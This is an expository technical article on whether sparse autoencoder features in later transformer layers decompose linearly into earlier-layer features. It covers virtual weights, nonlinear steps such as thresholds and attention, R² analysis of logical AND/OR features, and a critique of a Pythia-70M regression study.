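# Whether sparse features in deeper layers decompose linearly into earlier-layer features

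## Sparse features, layers and what a linear decomposition would be

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network and how that affects the network's behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a language model's activation at one layer, a dense vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, as a short list of active features from a large learned dictionary. Many features have a readable meaning. For example, one fires on Arabic text and another on citations in scientific papers. Researchers usually train a separate SAE at each layer, with an objective that concerns only that layer. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) point out in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* that this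 makes it hard to follow what a feature contributes to later layers. The simplest relation between layers would be linear, with a deeper feature equal to a fixed weighted sum of earlier-layer features.

A small example comes from Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Just after one of its feed-forward blocks, an SAE has a feature that fires on the words "former", "old" and "young". Just before the block, another SAE has a separate feature for each of the three words. The forum post *Finding sparse linear connections between features in LLMs* fits the later feature with this sum:

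$$z_{\text{later}} = 0.26\,z_{\text{former}} + 0.23\,z_{\text{old}} + 0.10\,z_{\text{young}}$$

On a token where the "former" feature has an activation of 9.4 and the other two are at zero, the sum predicts 2.4. If formulas this short held throughout a network, an analyst could explain a deep feature by listing the earlier-layer features in its formula, then explain each of those the same way, down to the input tokens.

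### The residual stream

A transformer splits text into tokens and keeps one running vector for each token position. This is the residual stream, and the usual way of reasoning about it goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The vector starts as an embedding of the token, to which some models add an embedding of the position. Each layer then adds two things to it. With $h_i$ for the vector at position $i$, a standard layer computes

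$$h_i' = h_i + \text{Attn}(h_1,\dots,h_i), \qquad h_i^{\text{next}} = h_i' + \text{MLP}(h_i')$$

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the attention block as taking in the current position and all earlier ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, the feed-forward block) takes in only the current position. Attention computes a weight for each position and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions. The MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Pythia models differ slightly in that their two blocks run in parallel on the same $h_i$.

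Attention heads and MLP neurons read from the residual stream and write to it through fixed linear maps, and their writes add up. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) bases its whole method on this. What layer 2 writes is still a term in the sum at layer 10, even if a later block cancels it by writing its negative. The nonlinear steps are inside the blocks. Attention weights depend on the input, the MLP applies a nonlinear function, and most models also rescale the vector before each block reads it. So we can't tell from the architecture alone whether later features decompose linearly into earlier ones. Some paths from an early feature to a late one are linear, others are nonlinear, and a given late feature may depend on both.

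### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025) formally state the two hypotheses that SAEs rest on in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*. Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, $h = Az$, where the columns of $A$ are the directions and $z$ lists how strongly each feature is present. The superposition hypothesis adds that there are more features than dimensions, so the directions must overlap.

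Overlap between feature directions makes it ambiguous which features produced a vector. For example, three feature directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three activations leaves the vector unchanged. A vector produced by one active feature therefore also fits infinitely many mixtures of all three. The assumption that few features are active at once picks out the right answer.

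Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make this precise. Suppose at most $K$ features fire on any input, and the directions are far enough apart that, for a fixed $\gamma > 0$, $\lVert Av\rVert \ge \gamma\lVert v\rVert$ whenever $v$ has at most $2K$ nonzero entries. Two codes with at most $K$ active features each differ by a vector $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries. If both codes give the same activation, then $Av = 0$, so $v = 0$ and the codes are the same. They also prove the stronger result that if the inputs activate the features in rich enough combinations, no other dictionary of the same size and sparsity describes the activations exactly, apart from a reordering. This theorem assumes that such features exist, and it depends on the richness condition. When two features always occur together, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes,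 no amount of training on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. An SAE's dictionary is one description of a layer, perhaps a good one, so any statement about how features decompose depends on the dictionaries chosen for both layers.

Reading features linearly also takes more dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) considers $m$ features of which $k$ fire at once. On the order of $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions suffice if the decoder can be nonlinear, but the number needed grows nearly as $k^2$ if a linear read-out has to recover each feature. Transformer blocks begin with linear read-outs, so a feature can be present in the residual stream and still reach a later block with interference from neighbouring features.

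The SAE itself is short enough to write in full. For an activation $h$ it computes

$$a = W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z = \sigma(a), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $a$ holds one pre-activation per feature. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of them to zero. A ReLU removes the negative values, a JumpReLU removes everything below a threshold, and TopK keeps only the $K$ largest. What remains is $z$, the feature activations. Row $i$ of the encoder matrix is the direction that feature $i$ responds to. Column $i$ of the decoder matrix, $d_i$, is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The activation thus splits into

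$$h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon = h - \hat h$ is the reconstruction error, the part that the SAE fails to rebuild. Training minimises $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$, usually with a penalty $\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$ that pushes activations towards zero. TopK needs no such penalty, since it fixes the number of active features directly. The penalty also shrinks the activations that survive, so that a weight fitted between two such dictionaries partly reflects how much each of them shrinks. For a sense of scale, Kaneko and colleagues use dictionaries sixteen times as wide as the model's activation, with 32 features active on a token. In GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, that makes 12,288 features.

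The error term matters when comparing layers because a later block receives $h$, not $\hat h$, so a downstream feature can depend on something in $\varepsilon$ that no upstream feature captures. When upstream features predict a downstream one badly, the network may have computed it nonlinearly, or the upstream dictionary may lack the relevant direction. A regression on feature activations alone is not enough to distinguish these two explanations.

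Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reserve "feature" for the numerical value and "concept" for the description that a person or a language model attaches to it. A linear decomposition is a claim about the numerical values, so it can be false even when the descriptions seem to fit together. For example, "former" and "old" might seem to combine into something like "past state" even though the activations do not add up.

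Researchers attach SAEs to the residual stream, the output of an MLP block, or the output of an attention block, and the choice changes what a linear result would mean. Between two points in the residual stream, the later activation is the earlier one plus whatever the blocks in between added, so many features should reappear for that reason alone. An MLP block's output contains only what that block adds. The sum for "former", "old" and "young" relates the residual stream to an MLP output, through the block's nonlinear function, so it cannot be explained by features simply persisting in the stream. A related tool, the transcoder, learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input with sparse features in between.

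### What "linear" can mean

Write $z^{\text{up}}$ for the activations of an upstream dictionary and $z^{\text{down}}$ for those of a downstream one. A linear decomposition, in the strict sense, is a claim about activations:

$$z^{\text{down}} = W z^{\text{up}}$$

with the same matrix $W$ on every input, possibly plus a constant. The post on Pythia-70M sets out its ideal in this form and asks in addition for a sparse $W$. Sparsity is what would make the result readable. A row of $W$ with three nonzero weights is an explanation of a feature. A row with 12,288 small weights may predict just as well, and nobody could read it.

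The claim is demanding, as a toy case shows. Suppose a downstream feature fires at strength 1 when two upstream features are both at 1, and stays at 0 when only one of them is. A weighted sum without a constant must give each upstream feature a weight of 0 to get the single cases right, so it predicts 0 for the pair. Adding a constant does not help, because the downstream feature is also 0 when neither upstream feature fires. Yet $\text{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 - 1)$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the upstream activations, reproduces the behaviour exactly. Some tests therefore check only whether the downstream pre-activation is a weighted sum, with the threshold applied afterwards. This is a weaker claim, because a feature can pass such a test and still implement a logical AND, which no linear map can.

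If both sides of $z^{\text{down}} = Wz^{\text{up}}$ refer to the same token, the formula also omits information that attention brings in from earlier positions. With 200 tokens of context and about 20 active features on each, the Pythia post counts some 4,000 active features within an attention block's reach, compared with 20 at the current position. To cover a downstream feature that attention builds from earlier words, $z^{\text{up}}$ must include the features at those positions.

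One can also make the claim about directions instead of activations: the decoder direction of a downstream feature is a combination of upstream decoder directions,

$$d^{\text{down}}_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\, d^{\text{up}}_i$$

With no limit on the number of terms, the claim is trivially true once the upstream dictionary spans the space, because every vector, even random noise, is then a linear combination of its members. With 12,288 directions in 768 dimensions, any 768 linearly independent members suffice, and the solutions for a single target form a family with 12,288 − 768 = 11,520 free dimensions. In the plane with three directions at 120 degrees, the vertical unit vector equals the second direction minus the third, divided by $\sqrt3$, but this equation is not evidence of where the vertical vector came from.

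The claim that a downstream direction is a linear combination of upstream directions is informative only if a few terms are enough, and even then it needs a baseline. If the 12,288 directions were random, the best single match for a new random direction would have a cosine of about 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of its squared length. Finding three upstream directions that rebuild 80% of a downstream direction would therefore be significant. The argument from Peng and colleagues' theorem applies here too, because decoder directions are also vectors. If a dictionary's directions are far enough apart and a combination has few enough terms, no other combination that short produces the same vector. Uniqueness is less certain in real dictionaries. Lee and colleagues derive a limit on how much the directions in a dictionary need to overlap and find that pretrained SAEs often exceed it. For 12,288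 directions in 768 dimensions, their formula puts the limit at a cosine of about 0.5. When two upstream directions are close together, a small error in the target is enough to swap one for the other in the decomposition.

Neither of these claims implies the other. The logical AND above could write along the sum of its two parents' directions, even though its activation is not a weighted sum of theirs. Conversely, an MLP could respond linearly to "former", "old" and "young" and write the result in a direction unrelated to the three upstream ones. Comparing decoder vectors is therefore not enough to establish whether a feature's activation is a weighted sum of earlier activations.

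The weakest claim is local linearity. Near one particular input $x_0$, almost any network satisfies

$$z^{\text{down}}_j(x) \approx z^{\text{down}}_j(x_0) + \sum_i J_{ji}(x_0)\,\bigl(z^{\text{up}}_i(x) - z^{\text{up}}_i(x_0)\bigr)$$

where $J_{ji}(x_0)$ is the derivative of the downstream feature with respect to the upstream one at that input. The weights carry the label $x_0$ because they change from input to input. Suppose a downstream feature equals the product $z_1z_2$. On an input where $z_2$ is 3, the local weight on $z_1$ is 3. Where $z_2$ is 0, it is 0. Each local description is correct, and no fixed $W$ exists. A related move is to freeze the attention weights and the rescaling at the values they take on one input, which makes some routes through the network exactly linear for that input. Such approximations are useful in practice: *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) employs them to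 find the SAE features with the most causal influence on a behaviour, and the connections between them. A strict linear decomposition implies local linearity with the same weights everywhere. The reverse inference fails, and papers that report "linear" connections between features are often reporting the local kind.

### Copying and combining

A strict linear decomposition can take two forms. The row of $W$ for a downstream feature may have a single large weight, in which case the feature is an upstream feature carried forward. The network needs no extra computation to preserve such a pass-through feature, since the residual stream keeps whatever later blocks don't remove. Alternatively, the row may have several sizeable weights, as with "former", "old" and "young", in which case the downstream feature groups things that upstream features represented separately.

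Circuit analysis depends on whether a deeper feature is a copy of an earlier one, a linear combination of several, or a nonlinear function of them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the model's computation that is responsible for a behaviour. Its nodes may be SAE features, and its edges represent information flowing through the residual stream. An edge between a feature and its own copy represents no new computation. Ten such edges in a row look like a ten-step mechanism, so the analyst should collapse them into one node. An edge into a feature that linearly combines earlier ones represents an actual step, and its weight also holds on other inputs. If the step is nonlinear, the analyst can still measure a weight on one prompt but can't assume it holds on others.

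If $z^{\text{down}} = Wz^{\text{up}}$ held for every feature, the layers in between would make nothing new available to a linear read-out. Whatever a read-out $p$ extracts from the downstream features, $p\cdot z^{\text{down}} = p\cdot Wz^{\text{up}}$, the read-out $W^{\top}p$ could already extract from the upstream ones. Deep networks evidently do more than that, so some of their features must break the formula, and the useful question is how many do, and which.

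### Measuring the fit

The standard score for a prediction is the variance explained,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_t-\hat y_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t-\bar y)^2}$$

where $y_t$ is the feature's true activation on token $t$, $\hat y_t$ the predicted one and $\bar y$ the mean. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is $1 - R^2$. Suppose a feature has activations 0, 0, 0, 4 and 6 on five tokens, and a weighted sum of upstream features predicts 0, 0, 2, 4 and 4. The mean is 2, the squared deviations from it add up to 32, and the squared errors add up to 8. So $R^2$ is 0.75 and the FVU is 0.25. Predicting the mean every time scores 0. Predicting zero every time does worse than that, with $R^2 = 1 - 52/32$, or about −0.63.

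Raw average error is nearly useless for judging predictions of sparse features. If a feature fires at strength 1 on one token in a thousand, a predictor that always outputs zero has a mean squared error of only 0.001, but its $R^2$ is about zero. The Pythia post counts a feature as linear when a linear map's error exceeds that of a small nonlinear network by less than 0.001, after scaling the errors by layer rather than by feature. A rarely firing feature can meet that standard even if neither model predicts it at all.

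An $R^2$ pooled over many features also hides how predictability varies between them. Kaneko and colleagues add up the squared errors over all features of a layer before they take the ratio. They standardise the pre-activations first, which keeps strongly firing features from dominating the total. When they predict the next layer's pre-activations from the current layer's in ordinary SAEs, they get values between 0.287 and 0.325 across eight models. A pooled value of 0.31 could arise because every feature is 31% predictable, or because about a third of the features are nearly perfect copies and the rest are unpredictable. The difference matters to anyone drawing a circuit, and telling the two cases apart requires a score for each feature.

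Their regression is also more lenient than a linear decomposition. It uses pre-activations, before TopK sets most of them to zero, and 12,288 pre-activations in general determine a 768-dimensional activation completely. The predictor can therefore use all the information in the earlier layer, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. A control that carries the earlier activation forward unchanged averages a pooled $R^2$ of 0.323 over the same models, about as high as the ordinary SAEs. Persistence in the residual stream is enough to produce an $R^2$ of that size, so it is not evidence that features combine.

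## What the transformer's architecture implies

The residual stream gives every earlier feature one linear route to every later feature at the same token position. An analyst can compute the strength of that route from the two layers' dictionaries without running the model. How closely a later feature decomposes linearly into earlier ones depends on how much of its input arrives by other routes.

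### A downstream pre-activation, term by term

Take one SAE at an early point in the residual stream and a second SAE at a later point. Let $e_j$ be the encoder direction of downstream feature $j$, meaning row $j$ of its encoder matrix, and $b_j$ its bias. The feature's pre-activation is

$$a_j = e_j\cdot h^{\text{down}} + b_j$$

Write $o_m$ for the outputs of the blocks between the two SAEs. The later activation, and the upstream SAE's split of the earlier one, are

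$$h^{\text{down}} = h^{\text{up}} + \sum_m o_m, \qquad h^{\text{up}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i + \varepsilon$$

Putting both into the first equation and multiplying out gives

$$a_j = \sum_i (e_j\cdot d_i)\,z_i \;+\; e_j\cdot\varepsilon \;+\; \sum_m e_j\cdot o_m \;+\; (b_j + e_j\cdot b_{\text{dec}})$$

The first term is a weighted sum of upstream feature activations, with the same weights on every input. The weight $V_{ji} = e_j\cdot d_i$ is called the virtual weight from upstream feature $i$ to downstream feature $j$. Elhage and colleagues introduced virtual weights for whole layers, as the product of one layer's output weights and a later layer's input weights. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to pairs of sparse features.

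The product uses the upstream feature's decoder direction and the downstream feature's encoder direction. Because the two directions play different roles, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats a feature as the pair. The virtual weight between two features can be small even when their decoder directions are similar.

A two-dimensional example shows how the terms add up. Let $e_j = (0.8, 0.6)$, and let two upstream features have decoder directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The virtual weights are 0.8 and 0.96. With activations of 2 and 1, the features contribute 1.6 + 0.96 = 2.56. If the reconstruction error adds −0.04, the blocks in between add −0.5 and the constants add −1, the pre-activation is 1.02.

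A virtual weight measures only the direct route from an upstream feature to a downstream one. It differs from an entry of the matrix $W$ in a linear decomposition because the block outputs $o_m$ also depend on the upstream features. Elhage and colleagues found MLP neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, which suggests that these neurons delete information from the stream. If a block between the two SAEs removes a feature in this way, the virtual weight can be 1 even though the downstream activation does not depend on the feature. Ameisen and colleagues therefore separate the direct residual route from routes through attention and routes through other features.

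How linear the result looks also depends on which features count as upstream. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu et al., 2024) trains SAEs on everything that writes into GPT-2's residual stream: the word embedding, every attention output and every MLP output. With all of those dictionaries upstream, the term for the blocks in between disappears, because each block's output is now a sum of features plus an error. The pre-activation is then exactly linear in the earlier features and errors. This is true by construction for any transformer and any set of dictionaries, so it isn't a discovery about the model. The nonlinear steps remain, but they are now between upstream features. It is an empirical claim, which could be false, that the features at a single earlier layer are enough.

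The identity also does not limit the sum to a few terms. According to the forum post *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, a feature from standard SAE training usually depends slightly on a long tail of upstream features, and these weak connections can add up to a large effect.

### Where linearity breaks

The last step in computing any feature is applying its own threshold. In the two-dimensional example, suppose feature $j$ uses a JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.9. It fires at 1.02. With everything else fixed, removing the second upstream feature lowers the pre-activation to 0.06, and removing the first lowers it to −0.58. Both values are below the threshold, so the activation drops to zero in either case. Removing either feature, or both, therefore reduces the activation by the full 1.02, although the two virtual contributions differ.

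With TopK, whether a feature fires also depends on other features, because its pre-activation has to be among the $K$ largest on the token. Suppose $K$ is 2 and three features have pre-activations of 3.0, 2.5 and 2.4. The third does not fire. If the second falls to 2.3, the third fires at 2.4 even though its own inputs haven't changed. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) derives the same product of upstream activation and virtual weight for transcoder features, but the derivation holds only for the features that TopK selects on a given input.

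Inside an MLP block, with $\phi$ for its nonlinear function, the effect of neuron $n$ on the downstream pre-activation is

$$(e_j\cdot w^{\text{out}}_n)\;\phi\bigl(w^{\text{in}}_n\cdot h\bigr)$$

where $w^{\text{in}}_n$ and $w^{\text{out}}_n$ are the neuron's input and output weights. The expression inside $\phi$ is still a weighted sum of upstream features, up to errors, constants and normalisation. The output is not, because the effect of one feature depends on where the others have placed the neuron on its curve. Elhage and colleagues conclude that their method of multiplying out weights cannot pass through an MLP. Ge and colleagues add that an analyst can then measure connections from upstream features to MLP outputs only by linear approximation, for small changes around one input.

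An MLP may still compute a linear function. GPT-2 uses the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and $\text{GELU}(x) - \text{GELU}(-x) = x$ exactly. Two neurons with opposite input weights and opposite output weights can therefore together pass a value through unchanged. The GELU allows nonlinear behaviour but doesn't require it for every feature, so only measurements on trained models can show how much of it occurs.

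Normalisation is a milder problem. Layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and bias. Elhage and colleagues point out that every step except the division is linear up to a constant. The division makes each feature's contribution depend on unrelated features. If an unrelated feature fires and raises the standard deviation from 2.0 to 2.5, everything else that the block receives shrinks by 20%. The factor is the same for all contributions on a given token, so their relative sizes don't change. The direct route between two SAEs on the unnormalised stream avoids normalisation.

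Attention combines a linear operation with a strongly nonlinear one. For one attention head, the contribution of upstream feature $i$ at position $s$ to downstream feature $j$ at position $t$ is

$$A_{ts}\,\bigl(e_j\cdot W_{OV}\,d_i\bigr)\,z_{i,s}$$

The matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head moves and is the same on every input, but the attention weight $A_{ts}$ changes with the input. Ge and colleagues show that the score behind this weight expands into a sum over pairs of features, one at each position, where every term contains the product of the two features' activations. A softmax then turns the scores into weights that sum to one. With only two positions and equal scores, each position gets a weight of 0.5. Raising one score by 2 increases its weight to 0.88, so the same feature at that position contributes 76% more.

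Ge and colleagues trace an example of this in GPT-2 Small. One feature of the second attention block fires on tokens inside square brackets, and an opening-bracket feature from the first MLP block provides most of its activation. On average, 83.8% of that contribution arrives through a single head. The head's weights are constant, but its attention to the opening bracket is strong at first and weakens as the sentence goes on, so the contribution fades with distance. At a token that follows a nested closing bracket, the opening-bracket feature supplies 314% of the final activation, and a closing-bracket feature cancels much of that contribution.

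When two contributions enter the same block, their joint effect need not be the sum of their separate effects. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, work out the leading term of the difference. For small changes $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ to a component's input, the joint effect on a task score exceeds the sum of the separate effects by approximately

$$\Delta_1^{\top} Q\,\Delta_2$$

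where $Q$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to that input. If everything after the input were linear, $Q$ would be zero. For the same reason, *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) warns against inferring from an SAE's linear decoder that the effects of its features add up: later computation can make them reinforce or suppress one another.

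### One pair of weights, two logical functions

Even with a single threshold, the simplest nonlinear step, the weights alone don't determine what function a feature computes. Suppose a downstream feature computes $\text{ReLU}(a + b - t)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the activations of two upstream features A and B, each either 0 or 1, and $t$ is the threshold.

With $t = 0.5$, the output is 0 when neither feature is active, 0.5 when one is and 1.5 when both are, so the downstream feature computes a logical OR of A and B. With $t = 1.5$, the output is 0.5 when both are active and 0 otherwise, so the downstream feature computes a logical AND. The weights are 1 and 1 in both cases, so the two downstream features would look identical in a table of virtual weights. A regression on pre-activations wouldn't distinguish them either, since $a + b - t$ is linear for any $t$.

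Networks have the capacity to compute a great many ANDs. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) first considers using one ReLU neuron for each pair of inputs. A dictionary of 12,288 features has about 75 million pairs, far more than any layer has neurons. The paper then gives a construction in which each neuron serves many pairs by checking whether at least two inputs in a small random subset are active. A linear read-out estimates whether a particular pair is active by averaging over the neurons whose subsets contain both inputs. Other active inputs cause some interference, but the average stays close to the right answer when few inputs are active at once. For a permitted error $\epsilon$, the number of neurons grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the required number of neurons also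 depends on how the network encodes its inputs, how sparse they are and whether later layers must compute with the results. These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

### When a logical function looks linear

The score from regressing the output of an AND or an OR on its two inputs depends mainly on how often the inputs are active. Let the inputs A and B be independent, each active with probability $p$, and let the target be 1 when the logical condition holds and 0 otherwise.

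For the AND, the target is $ab$. With independent inputs, the best weight on each one is its covariance with the target divided by its own variance:

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(ab,\,a)}{\text{Var}(a)} = \frac{p^2 - p^3}{p(1-p)} = p$$

The best affine fit, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant, is therefore $p(a+b) - p^2$. The variance of this prediction is $2p^3(1-p)$, and the variance of the target is $p^2(1-p^2)$. Dividing the first by the second gives

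$$R^2_{\text{AND}} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

The OR needs no new derivation. "A or B" is false exactly when A and B are both inactive, so it is one minus an AND of two events that each have probability $1-p$. Subtracting from one doesn't change $R^2$. Replacing $p$ with $1-p$ gives

$$R^2_{\text{OR}} = \frac{2(1-p)}{2-p}$$

with a weight of $1-p$ on each input.

An exception, "A and not B", has the value $a(1-b) = a - ab$. If B fires only when A does, then $ab = b$, and the value is exactly $a - b$. For example, a feature for city names other than Paris equals $a - b$, where A fires on city names and B fires on "Paris".

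| Downstream feature | Best affine fit | R² at p = 0.01 | R² at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | $(1-p)(a+b) + p^2$ | 0.995 | 0.667 |
| A and B | $p(a+b) - p^2$ | 0.020 | 0.667 |
| A and not B, with B only inside A | $a - b$ | 1 | 1 |

At $p = 0.5$, a linear fit scores the same on the AND and the OR. At $p = 0.01$, which is closer to how rarely SAE features fire, the OR looks almost perfectly linear and the AND almost unpredictable. The scores differ because the OR varies much more than the AND, while the errors are the same size, $(a-p)(b-p)$ for the AND and the negative of that for the OR. In a million tokens, A and B each fire on about 10,000 and coincide on about 100. The OR is active on about 19,900 tokens, and the linear fit is badly wrong only on the 100 where both inputs fire, predicting 1.98 instead of 1. The AND is active only on those 100 tokens.

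When features are sparse, unions and exceptions pass a linear test, but true conjunctions don't. A high $R^2$ therefore doesn't rule out a threshold in the mechanism, because the test mostly detects conjunctions. This calculation treats activations as 0 or 1. In real dictionaries they vary in strength, and $a - b$ cancels completely only if A and B are equally strong on the exceptional tokens.

The "former", "old" and "young" example from Pythia-70M is even easier to fit linearly, because a token can be only one of the three words. If at most one of several inputs is active at a time, and each is either 0 or 1, then every function of them is affine. The constant is the output when no input is active, and each weight is the change in output when that input is active. The MLP block could process the three words in any way and the fit would still be exact. Only variation in activation strength,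 or a token on which two of the features are active together, could reveal a nonlinear step.

Broad unions do less well when their members are independent. For $k$ inputs that each fire with probability $p$, the same derivation gives

$$R^2 = \frac{k\,p\,(1-p)^{k-1}}{1-(1-p)^k}$$

which at $p = 0.01$ is 0.99 for three inputs and 0.58 for a hundred. A general feature that covers a hundred narrow ones may therefore fail a linear test because its inputs overlap too often, even though it is a plain union.

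A linear fit can also score highly while missing a condition. Suppose A and B are independent and each fires with probability 0.01. The best fit for "A and not B" is then roughly $0.99a - 0.01b$, with an $R^2$ of 0.99. B gets almost no weight because it fires on only 1% of the tokens where A fires. Anyone who reads the formula as an explanation of the feature will miss that B turns it off.

### What correlated features do to the weights

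These results assume that the upstream features either fire independently or exclude one another, except in the case with B inside A. Real features often co-occur, and this correlation changes the fitted weights in ways unrelated to the network's connections.

Suppose the downstream feature is a copy of A. Both A and B fire on 1% of tokens, and B is active on half of the tokens where A is. A regression on both features correctly gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0. A regression on B alone gives B a weight of about 0.49, although B contributes nothing to the downstream feature. The same happens if the upstream dictionary lacks A and leaves A's direction in the reconstruction error. A better dictionary would then change B's weight without any change in the model.

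If two upstream features nearly always fire together and with equal strength, the data determine the sum of their weights but hardly constrain the difference. Weights of 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 3 and −2 all give almost the same predictions. SAEs also tend to split one direction into many narrow features. In *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, one feature that fires on capitalised words after "of" has 169 upstream connections, most of them to features that appear to fire on "of" in different contexts. Its formula is long because the upstream dictionary splits "of" into many features, when a single "of" direction would have been enough.

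Virtual weights do not depend on the data, but correlations in the data can still make them misleading. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example from a one-layer transformer that has no normalisation, so every route through its weights is a fixed product of matrices. One feature fires strongly on newline tokens, yet its weight from the newline token is small. Its largest positive weights come from token positions, and its strongest negative weights come from some whitespace tokens on which it fires weakly. The positional input also reaches the feature through attention. The contributions from the two routes are strongly anti-correlated and add up to a roughly constant value, so the largest positive weights have almost no influence on when the feature fires.

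Correlation can make even a conjunction look linear. If A and B are each active on 1% of tokens, but B fires on half of the tokens where A does, the best linear fit for "A and B" gives each a weight of 0.33, up from 0.01 under independence, and its $R^2$ rises from 0.02 to 0.67. The downstream feature is the same AND gate in both cases. A linear decomposition requires the same weights on every input, so weights that shift with the frequency of co-occurrence suggest that the relation is not linear. Testing the fit on held-out text from the same corpus would not reveal the problem, but testing it on text where A and B rarely coincide would, because the fit would predict about a third of the full activation wherever only one of them fires.

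## Regression tests between the features of two layers

A regression measures how well a weighted sum of earlier-layer features predicts a later-layer feature on real text, which virtual weights cannot do because they come from the dictionaries alone. The analyst records both layers' features on many tokens, fits the matrix $W$ in $z^{\text{down}} = Wz^{\text{up}}$ and measures the remaining error. Logan Riggs, Sam Mitchell and Adam Kaufman made the first direct test of this kind in *Finding sparse linear connections between features in LLMs* (December 2023), the source of the formula for "former", "old" and "young". They conclude that a large majority of the features an MLP block writes are close to linear in the features it reads.

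### Four maps across one MLP block

The test uses Pythia-70M. In each of layers 1 to 5, one SAE reconstructs the residual stream before the MLP and another reconstructs the MLP's output. Because an MLP takes in only the current position, the upstream features at a token contain everything that determines the downstream features there, apart from the upstream SAE's reconstruction error.

Riggs and colleagues train four maps from the upstream features $x$ to the downstream features $y$, using only the mean squared error:

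| Map | Formula |
|---|---|
| Linear | $y = Wx$ |
| Linear with output ReLU | $y = \text{ReLU}(Wx)$ |
| One hidden layer | $y = W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1x)$ |
| One hidden layer with output ReLU | $y = \text{ReLU}(W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1x))$ |

Adding a constant to each map did not lower the error, so the maps don't include one. In every layer, the four losses fall into two pairs. The two maps without a hidden layer have about the same loss, and the two with a hidden layer have lower losses on average. Adding a ReLU to the output makes little difference.

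Conjunctions of earlier-layer features would show up as better predictions from the model with a hidden layer than from the models without one. Neither a plain weighted sum nor $\text{ReLU}(w_1a + w_2b)$ can compute "A and B" without a constant. A hidden layer can, because $\text{ReLU}(a) - \text{ReLU}(a-b)$ equals 1 when $a$ and $b$ are both 1, and 0 if either is 0.

Riggs and colleagues then compare the linear and hidden-layer maps feature by feature, using their threshold of 0.001 on the scaled difference in error.

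| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features counted as linear | 78% | 96% | 97% | 98% | 99.1% |

For some features the linear map even has the lower error, which they put down to noise.

### What the percentages measure

These percentages do not measure accuracy, since a feature that neither map predicts also passes. How strict the threshold is depends on how often and how strongly a feature fires. Dividing a difference in error by the feature's variance turns it into a difference in $R^2$. A feature that fires at strength $s$ on a fraction $p$ of tokens has variance $s^2p(1-p)$. For a scaled strength of 1, the threshold works out as follows:

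| Fires on | Variance | Largest gap in R² that still counts as linear |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of tokens | 0.0475 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.10 |
| 0.2% | 0.0020 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 1.00 |

In the last row, a feature would pass even if the hidden-layer map predicted it perfectly and the linear map didn't predict it at all. A feature that never fires passes automatically.

Riggs and colleagues don't give firing rates, but their other figures can be used to make a rough estimate. About 20 features are active on a token, and the upstream dictionary has more than 3,000 entries, since one of its features is number 3,021. Its average feature therefore fires on at most about 0.7% of tokens. If the downstream dictionary is similar, a feature with that firing rate and a scaled strength of 1 passes with an $R^2$ gap of up to 0.15. Many features probably fire less often than the average, because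 a few frequent ones raise it.

The test is strict for strongly firing features. A feature that fires on 0.2% of tokens at a strength of 10 passes only if the gap in $R^2$ is below about 0.005. This matters for the second finding, that the features with the largest differences are mostly "outlier" features. These have very high activations and fire on the first few tokens of a text or on its first period or line break. Four of the five least linear features in layer 2 are outliers, as are the top two in layer 1. Riggs and colleagues infer that outliers are the features the network computes nonlinearly. But a feature that fires ten times as strongly shows a hundred times the difference for the same gap in $R^2$, so an absolute threshold would single out the outliers even if they were no less linear than the rest.

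Layer 5 has one of the largest average gaps between the linear and hidden-layer maps, yet also the highest share of linear features. A single outlier may account for much of that gap, since the layer's least linear feature has a scaled difference of 1.56 and the next has 0.012.

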